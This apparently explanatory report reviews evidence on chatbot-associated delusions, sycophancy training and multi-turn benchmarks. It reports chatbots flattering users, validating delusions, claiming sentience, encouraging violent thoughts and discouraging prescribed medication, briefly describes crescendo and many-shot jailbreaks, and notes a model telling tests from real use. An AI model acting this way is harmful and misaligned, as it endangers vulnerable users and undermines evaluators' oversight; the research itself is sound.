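*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a stronger case for a chatbot setting off an illness. A man in his twenties used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then began asking it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement, that he had found a way to predict the stock market, and that this would protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

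The student agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. His doctors found no physical illness, no history of drug use and no history of mental illness in him or his family. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he went home. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is stronger evidence than Ms. A's case because the student had no earlier diagnosis and was not taking a stimulant. However, bipolar disorder often begins with a manic episode at about his age, even in people who have never used a chatbot.

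The other two patients had taken drugs that can cause psychosis. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old freelancer who called the police from a hotel because he felt "spooked". He had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools and sleeping very little. He believed that unseen forces were targeting him for writing about AI "quantum research". He had a history of anxiety and drug-induced psychosis, and tests indicated that he was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He declined treatment and left the next day, so the outcome is unknown. Caldwell and Ho attribute his condition mainly to drugs but suspect a feedback loop in which his beliefs led him to work longer with AI, the longer hours reduced his sleep, and the lack of sleep made the beliefs worse.

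Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes their patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had used AI at home and at work for several years. He became manic after taking a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and slept about five hours in six nights. During that time he talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". When he asked it what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and praised him for checking. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

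The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and later spent six weeks in a private unit. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and describe any contribution from ChatGPT as speculative. The patient wrote afterwards that he had come to trust AI after years of finding it reliable. His case shows that a chatbot can interfere with treatment even if it did not start the illness.

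Doctors have described fewer patients than the number of published papers on the subject suggests. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, refer to 35 reported instances, but their sources include opinion articles, a survey of Chinese students and a review of cases from the press. One of the case reports describes a man whose paranoia and hallucinations came from bromide poisoning, after a chatbot's advice led him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Such advice can cause psychosis without reinforcing a delusion. The factors that Abesadze and colleagues found most often were earlier psychiatric illness, drug use, disturbed sleep and prolonged chatbot use. Because they chose clinically detailed and representative reports and had no comparison group, they cannot say how much each factor raises the risk.

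Clinicians also see people who are harmed more by compulsive use than by a false belief. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes users who become absorbed in a project they are creating with a chatbot. They feel elated and neglect food, sleep and other people, much as in mania, but their beliefs about the project may not be clearly delusional. An engineer or founder in this state could easily be mistaken for someone working hard before a launch.

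### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The largest set of individual reports comes from the Human Line Project, the support organisation to which Brooks and several others belong. From August 2025 to February 2026, it collected accounts of harm to mental health through a form on its website, removed identifying details and passed the accounts to researchers at King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) excludes duplicates and responses with too little detail, leaving 185 accounts. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Two clinicians rated each account, and a third settled disagreements.

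Of the 185 accounts, 102 (55.1 percent) were judged to describe delusions. Among these, 56.9 percent involved grandiose beliefs and 34.3 percent persecutory ones. Nearly half involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and about one in six involved a supposed scientific discovery. Chatbots had reportedly validated the beliefs in 49 percent of the delusional accounts. Among all 185 people, 21.1 percent were hospitalized and 16.8 percent lost a job.

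The clinicians often disagreed about whether someone was deluded. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accounts were short, and many did not describe how firmly the person held a belief or whether they had tested it, which clinicians need to know to distinguish a delusion from a strongly held wrong idea. Some of the 102 people may therefore have had false convictions but no illness.

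Reports from users and from people close to them also differed widely.

| Feature | Users' own reports (95) | Reports by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 38 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% (form did not ask) |
| Known to be employed | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
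| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |

Across the whole sample, 32.4 percent had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9 percent an earlier psychotic disorder. These figures may be too low, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses and recorded one only if the writer mentioned it. Among users who reported on themselves, more than half had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only about one in twelve had a psychotic disorder. The sample therefore suggests that many people with no known psychosis were affected, but not that most of them had no psychiatric history.

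The differences in delusions and insight may arise because someone who still believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission has no reason to fill in a form about harm, while a relative does. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report the more severe and conspicuous cases.

The survey contains little information about work. It lists 47 people as employed, 6 as unemployed and 132 as unknown. The form for relatives and friends has 13 questions, none of them about occupation. Reports of job loss show that a person had been employed, but not what kind of work they did. Work or education was a reason for using the chatbot in 16.2 percent of the accounts, compared with 20 percent for companionship.

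For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive work with the chatbot on technical projects and grand theories. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and some lost sleep and money. These accounts closely resemble the press cases, perhaps partly because people who recognise themselves in the press coverage are more likely to volunteer.

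### Hospital records

Hospital records avoid some of these problems, because patients do not have to blame a chatbot to be included. The Vanderbilt study mentioned earlier, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), is the most detailed. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, covering 215,712 people who had received mental health care. They then narrowed the results to patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, read their notes, and found 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013 percent of everyone treated.

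Seventeen of the 28 patients (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of patients who used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 29 percent of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible because someone with a new delusion has not yet learned to recognise it. But the groups are small, and doctors may ask more questions about a first episode and so find more chatbot use.

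Most of the patients in their first psychotic episode had already been treated for psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 24 had already had outpatient treatment and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had outpatient treatment, and at least five must have been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that chatbot use had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

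The rate of 0.013 percent is probably too low, because it depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and written down the answer. A Danish search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, had the same limitation. The researchers found 181 notes about chatbots in the records of 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients may have been harmed, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38. Aarhus University reports that such notes became more common over time, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors asking about it.

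*AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) reports that the UCSF psychiatrist Keith Sakata had treated 12 hospital patients and three outpatients for psychosis linked to chatbots. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist saw seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them had no earlier mental illness. Her patients may overlap with the 28 in the Vanderbilt study. These counts show that clinicians are seeing such patients, but a specialist who has been named in the press will receive more of them than a typical colleague.

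### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the most widely quoted figure. The company estimated that around 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

The estimate counts users whose messages contain possible signs, and nobody examined those users. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 out of 10 million users are having an emergency, and that a system detects 900 of them but wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 6,000 people by mistake, for a total of 6,900,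 or 0.07 percent of all users. Only 13 percent of those flagged would be real cases. OpenAI did not give its system's error rates in the announcement, so the true number could be well below 560,000. It could also be higher, if the system misses many people whose delusions look like ordinary enthusiasm for a project.

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many became ill through using ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly three people in a thousand, and many of them presumably use chatbots. The estimate also covers only one week, and multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same people may show signs in more than one week.

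Bergson and colleagues' 0.013 percent and OpenAI's figures measure different things, so neither can confirm the other, although Bergson and colleagues say that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's. Theirs is the share of mental health patients, over more than three years, who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and recorded harm from a chatbot. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who show possible signs in one week, whether or not ChatGPT played any part.

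### Whether professionals are over-represented

None of this research shows that professionals, or people in authority, are more likely than others to develop AI-associated delusions. To show that, researchers would need to compare the share of professionals among people with such delusions with their share among equally heavy chatbot users. If 40 percent of affected people were professionals, for example, their risk would be above average only if they made up less than 40 percent of those users. Both shares are unknown. The Vanderbilt study gives patients' ages, diagnoses and treatment histories but not their occupations, and OpenAI does not break down its estimate by occupation.

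The Human Line sample cannot fill this gap, because people chose whether to take part. They had to hear of the project, believe that a chatbot had done harm and be willing to describe it. An articulate professional who follows technology news might be more likely than average to take part, while a doctor who worries about losing a medical licence might be less likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Even the 47 people known to be employed are weak evidence, since someone who loses a good job during an episode is more likely to mention work than someone who had no job to lose.

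No one checked the histories in the survey against medical records. A husband may not know that his wife took medication for depression before they met, and a user may leave out a diagnosis that seems irrelevant or embarrassing. Such omissions would make the survey overstate how many people were previously healthy. Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early warning of possible harm, and say the results do not show how common the harm is or what causes it.

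### What "no history of mental illness" can hide

Reports about capable people often state that they had no history of mental illness, which readers may take to mean they had no particular vulnerability. The statement is sometimes wrong. The Dallas Express wrote in *Are chatbots quietly driving people into psychosis* (2026) that Ms. A had "no prior psychiatric history". The case report lists three earlier diagnoses, though she had no history of psychosis or mania. OpenAI pointed out to Schechner and Jargon that she was also taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, had gone long stretches without sleep and had described herself as prone to "magical thinking".

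When the statement is true, it may only mean that nobody had made a diagnosis yet. Many people with bipolar disorder study or work successfully before their first episode. Under DSM-5, a single manic episode not explained by drugs or physical illness is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Psychotic illnesses also tend to begin in early adulthood, and the patients' median age was 27.5. This explanation is less convincing for someone like Biesma, whose doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder when he was around 50, but first episodes do occur that late.

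A week of all-night chats may be the first sign of a mania already under way, rather than its cause. But Ms. A missed her first night of sleep because she was on call, and she had not yet opened ChatGPT. Lawyers preparing for trial, founders before a launch and executives crossing time zones also lose sleep because of their jobs. If chatbots are most dangerous to people who are short of sleep, working conditions could matter more than any trait of professionals, but nobody has tested this.

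Stimulants can bring on psychosis in a small minority of people who take them, and they also make it easier to stay up with a chatbot. *Playing with the dials of belief* mentions early cases among people who took amphetamines and among Parkinson's patients on drugs that mimic dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. It suggests that these drugs may heighten the appeal of a chatbot that keeps praising the user and continuing the conversation, but cautions that their apparent effect may instead come from how much people used chatbots and how vulnerable they already were.

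Pierre and colleagues list many other factors that an interviewer could miss, including recent stress, a family history of psychosis, cannabis, caffeine and a willingness to suspend disbelief. They are right that journalists rarely ask about all of these, but almost every adult has at least one. If caffeine use or a willingness to suspend disbelief is enough to make someone vulnerable, then the claim that chatbots affect only vulnerable people cannot be disproved and offers no reassurance. A useful account of vulnerability would have to include how much each factor raises the risk.

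### Cause or coincidence

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who helped write up Ms. A's case, distinguishes three possible relations between chatbots and psychosis in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, much as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbot use could also cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make the illness start sooner or become worse in someone already predisposed to it. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he says a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

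Chance alone would produce many cases. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, roughly in line with common estimates, then 800 million chatbot users would have 200,000 first episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would be engineers or doctors, many would talk to a chatbot about their new ideas, and their families would later find the conversations. Pierre and colleagues accept that recent coverage could partly reflect a moral panic.

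What happened inside the conversations is harder to explain as coincidence. After reading Ms. A's chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusions and had not simply become their subject. It supplied details, such as the resurrection tools, and encouraged her to continue as she lost touch with reality. In the student's case, ChatGPT consistently endorsed the beliefs during the eight weeks in which they grew. In the editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard hypothesizes that chatbots may have a specific effect on mania as well as on delusions. Shah and Morrin describe the proposed process as a kind of emotional contagion, in which an excited user would get excited replies that would raise the user's mood further.

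These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because an episode can have more than one cause. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* quotes the psychiatrist who chairs its department as saying that psychosis often starts when something happens to an already vulnerable person, such as a first try of a strong drug or the loss of a job. Doctors regard the drug or the loss as a trigger even though most people go through such things without becoming psychotic. Nobody can know whether Ms. A would have slept off her on-call shift and gone back to work if she had not opened ChatGPT, but if she would have, then ChatGPT was one cause of her first episode, along with the lost sleep and possibly the stimulant.

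A chatbot could also affect one part of an episode without causing the rest. It might determine what a delusion is about, make the person more certain of it or persuade them to refuse treatment, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Shah and Morrin's patient. The evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions and complicate treatment is fairly good, because doctors can read what the chatbot wrote and see what the patient did next. There is much less evidence that they start psychotic illnesses in people who would otherwise have stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, argues that the evidence so far cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

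Better evidence would have to show whether symptoms or heavier chatbot use came first. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and notes that disturbed sleep and social withdrawal may come before the obvious breakdown. If lost sleep and racing thoughts regularly preceded the increase in chatbot use, that increase would look more like a symptom. The chatbot would be more likely to have played a causal role if people were sleeping and working normally until the conversations intensified. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, to compare with what it knows about their mental health. This may help establish the order of events for people who seek treatment, but it will miss professionals who hide an episode from their doctors and colleagues.

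## How chatbots come to agree with false beliefs

Chatbots agree with false beliefs mainly because developers train them partly on what people like to hear, and because each new reply builds on what is already in the conversation, including earlier mistakes. A chatbot can therefore tell a recruiter that he has broken modern encryption without being instructed to deceive him.

### Training on approval

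After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to make it a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

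What a model learns depends on how developers weight each signal. Suppose the logistics planner with the faulty routing formula asks a model whether she has made a breakthrough. One answer points out that she counted a depot twice, and it gets invented scores of 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval. Another calls the formula promising and gets 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. A developer can therefore reward flattery without intending to.

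*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on human preferences pushes models to favour answers that match the user's views over true ones. It also cites evidence that training a model to sound warm makes it validate incorrect beliefs more often.

People seem to prefer agreement, even when it serves them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Science published in 2026. In two studies, participants got advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. This may be because the sycophantic answers mentioned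 the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

These participants were discussing quarrels, and the results don't show that flattery made anyone delusional. But they imply that a company that judged its models by user ratings of quality, trust and repeat use would have picked the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, including people who are neither vulnerable nor naive about technology.

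### The GPT-4o update and its aftermath

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

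According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's automated tests missed this because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". If people generally prefer flattering answers, as Cheng and colleagues found, a trial based on what users liked was likely to favour a sycophantic model.

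OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The most flattering version was in general use for only a few days, but withdrawing it did not remove the underlying problem, as Brooks's later spiral shows.

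By that October, GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI announced that month that an update had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent across several areas of mental health, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. For conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, it estimated a 65 percent reduction in real use. OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses, with the smallest improvement in conversations about severe symptoms.

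In a separate automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92 percent of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27 percent for the August version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tended to handle them badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Even so, the August result suggests that a less flattering model is not necessarily safe. The experts rating responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so it remains somewhat unclear what counts as a good response to a delusion.

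In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model they say OpenAI retired in 2026, and found that it also supported delusional beliefs in a long conversation. They suggest that later updates amplified this existing weakness by making the model more flattering and better at forming emotional bonds. Reports of AI-associated delusions became common only about a year after the model's release, though increased attention could also explain part of the rise.

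### How a false premise carries forward

Training makes a chatbot generally inclined to agree, and the conversation determines what it agrees with. Language models pick up patterns from the text they receive, which researchers call in-context learning. If someone pastes in three emails in a clipped, formal style and asks for a fourth, the model will usually match the style without being told to. It can match a premise in the same way. After 50 replies that treat a routing formula as a law of nature, a 51st that does the same fits the pattern better than one that asks for evidence.

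Early chatbots could not sustain a premise for long. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words at a time, so after a handful of exchanges it lost the beginning of the conversation. GPT-4o could take in more than 30 times as much, and some later models can handle over a million tokens (word fragments). Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this increase. The same capacity lets an engineer discuss a long design document with a chatbot, so developers are unlikely to remove it.

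People who deliberately try to break a model's safety rules already exploit long conversations. In a "crescendo" attack, the attacker starts with harmless requests and escalates, using the model's own earlier answers to justify each step. Another method fills the conversation with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. Someone who is becoming deluded isn't trying to break the rules, but Nicholls and colleagues point out that a long conversation about a growing belief may weaken a model's safeguards in much the same way.

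A model's answers can shift even when nobody is trying to break its rules. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) summarises experiments in which models took part in debates or attempts at persuasion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The models' stated positions drifted as the conversations went on, without any retraining. A user who returns to a subject every evening may mistake the chatbot's growing agreement for a considered change of mind, when the main change is in the text it is responding to.

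Stored memory can extend this process from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally. A short note saying that a user "has discovered a new routing law" would preserve the claim without the doubts that came with it.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, is the first in-depth study of real conversations from delusional spirals. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some through a survey and some through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o was used in 81 percent of the chats and GPT-5 in about 12 percent.

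The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read through logs and drew up a list of 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. One code marks chatbot messages that give grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. It processed each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement between the model and the raters was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters.

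| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages |
|---|---|
| Any form of sycophancy | More than 70% |
| Gives grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% |
| Restates what the user has said | 36.3% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% |
| Says that other people admire the user | 3.6% |

The first figure is more than 80 percent in the paper's introduction, but more than 70 percent in its results and the researchers' later summary. It includes restatements of what the user said as well as flattery, and good therapists and managers also restate what people tell them. The figure for grand significance is harder to explain innocently. One chatbot told a user that the idea they had just described was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots restate a user's remark, extend it, and then tell the user that it was unique and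 had huge implications.

Chatbots claimed to be sentient in all but one of the 19 logs, and did so more often after a user had treated them as people. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than 50 percent longer after a sentience claim than after other messages. These claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to prompt them.

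The chatbots sometimes also agreed with dangerous plans. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of these cases and discouraged violence in only about a sixth.

These percentages don't describe ordinary chatbot use. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion and did not code a comparison set of harmless conversations. Agreement and exaggerated praise appeared throughout the conversations they did study. Jared Moore, who led the study, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* that chatbots are "trained to be overly enthusiastic" and often put delusional thoughts in a positive light.

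### Tests that use long conversations

Testing a chatbot by sending it one worrying message and grading the reply misses most of a delusional spiral, which builds up over hundreds of messages. It also misses beliefs that sound reasonable on their own. A first message asking for help with a theory of prime numbers gives little reason for concern, and may look worrying only after the user writes about warning the government in message 200.

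Nicholls and colleagues measured the effect of conversation history. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping Lee document his evidence. The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. The models received the chatbot's side of the conversation as if they had written it. Human raters scored the risk of each response from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had produced it.

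GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness in a first message, it said it had none, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind", an answer that a test without history would have missed. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier with more history. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest overall score, 1.91, and was already risky at the first message. It told a user who saw a malevolent being in the mirror to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards.

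Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored only 0.26 and 0.12. With more conversation history, they challenged the belief more and did more to direct the user to help, apparently because they had more evidence that something was wrong. Long conversations therefore do not necessarily make a chatbot less safe. But the test used one partly staged conversation, and each model usually answered each message only once, so small differences between models mean little.

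Nicholls and colleagues also found that praise and risk did not consistently go together. GPT-4o flattered Lee only mildly in these tests, but it readily accepted his beliefs as true. When he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication, it gave him the sound advice to consult the prescriber, but it also accepted his claim that the drug was dulling his perception of the simulation. Testing for compliments alone, or for correct medical advice alone, would have missed this agreement.

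*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 stretches of real conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had shared their chat logs. After each of the person's messages, the model being tested received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The next test returned to the original conversation, so a model never had to respond to a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

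GPT-5.4 showed behaviours in the delusional category in 15.6 percent of the replies scored for it, a large fall from GPT-4o's 50.3 percent on the same test. The original chatbot replies, most of them written by GPT-4o, had a rate of 86.2 percent, but comparing GPT-5.4 with them exaggerates the progress because the researchers had picked those conversations for the chatbots' bad replies. Newer models were not always better. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate than GPT-4o, at 32.3 percent, while the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 still had a rate of about 70 percent.

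A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest rate of sycophancy in DelusionEval, at 9.9 percent, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5 percent of the cases where it should have. Adding 350 earlier messages also raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41.1 percent.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined how soon models detect a problem. In late 2025, each of 15 models received the same 30 messages, one per day, from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. The user's odd experiences gradually turned into psychotic ideas about technology, including the AI itself. Four psychology students rated whether each reply still took the messages at face value or had begun to treat them as possible signs of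 illness.

| Model | First treated the messages as possible illness | Did so consistently | First advised a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | Day 21 |
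| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never | Never | Never |

Three older Claude models, not listed here, first recognised the problem between days 22 and 26. Sterna and colleagues do not consider the earliest response the best. They fault Claude Haiku 4.5 for introducing a medical explanation too soon and for telling the user to stop talking to it on 28 of the 30 days, which could drive away someone who is merely tired and worried. The two GPT-5.1 models had the opposite weakness, as they eventually recognised a crisis but kept presenting themselves as the user's helper and never suggested a break. Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days could change in a second run.

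Long conversations contain distress as well as false beliefs, and either could make a model respond badly. To separate their effects, Aquilina and colleagues created pairs of 16-turn conversations in which a simulated user was equally distressed but was delusional in only one. All six models tested did well when the user was distressed but not delusional. When the user was delusional, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed the false belief to some degree in 41 percent of its replies, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53 to 61 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each did so in below 5 percent. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce these confirmations. Having it check for delusional beliefs and giving it guidance on how to respond helped, but the weaker models were also poor at spotting delusions.

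The tests by Nicholls, Sterna and the DelusionEval team fixed the user's side of the conversation in advance, so they can't show whether a real user would have calmed down after a sceptical reply or argued back until the model gave way. Researchers also usually connect to a model directly instead of using the app, where stored memory and the developer's instructions can change the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared direct access with the app for GPT-4o and GPT-5 because almost nobody tests the version people use. Moore and colleagues think DelusionEval may underestimate how often some chatbots behave badly in practice, partly because it leaves out memory.

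### The models of late 2026

Most of these scores are already out of date. The independent tests described here extend to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not to the models released in November 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduce. A system card is a developer's own report on how it tested a model and what it found. These cards are usually the first evidence about a new model's behaviour, though they come from the company selling it.

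In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Developers have to balance these two faults, because a model that doubts everything would be of little use to a researcher with a sound but unusual idea. In September, Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing. In multi-turn conversations, the model did about as well as its predecessor.

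OpenAI has also begun to test whole conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The card also covers mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, and the October report on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes another test, MentalHealthBench. Progress on self-harm may not carry over to grandiose beliefs, because someone who thinks he has solved fusion energy is often cheerful, asks technical questions and shows none of the signs of despair that self-harm tests are designed to detect.

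A good test score may also be a less reliable guide to everyday use than it seems. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but the company considers the trend worth watching closely. If a future model were sceptical mainly when it detected a test, developers could again release a sycophantic model that had passed all their checks.

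## How repeated agreement raises confidence

A person may feel they have eight pieces of evidence for an idea after a chatbot has approved it eight times. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the chatbot approves bad ideas, which few users know. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a person can overestimate the support these approvals provide.

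### What an approving reply is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If an idea has a 10 percent chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 9, because it is nine times as likely to be wrong. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the idea is right than if it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

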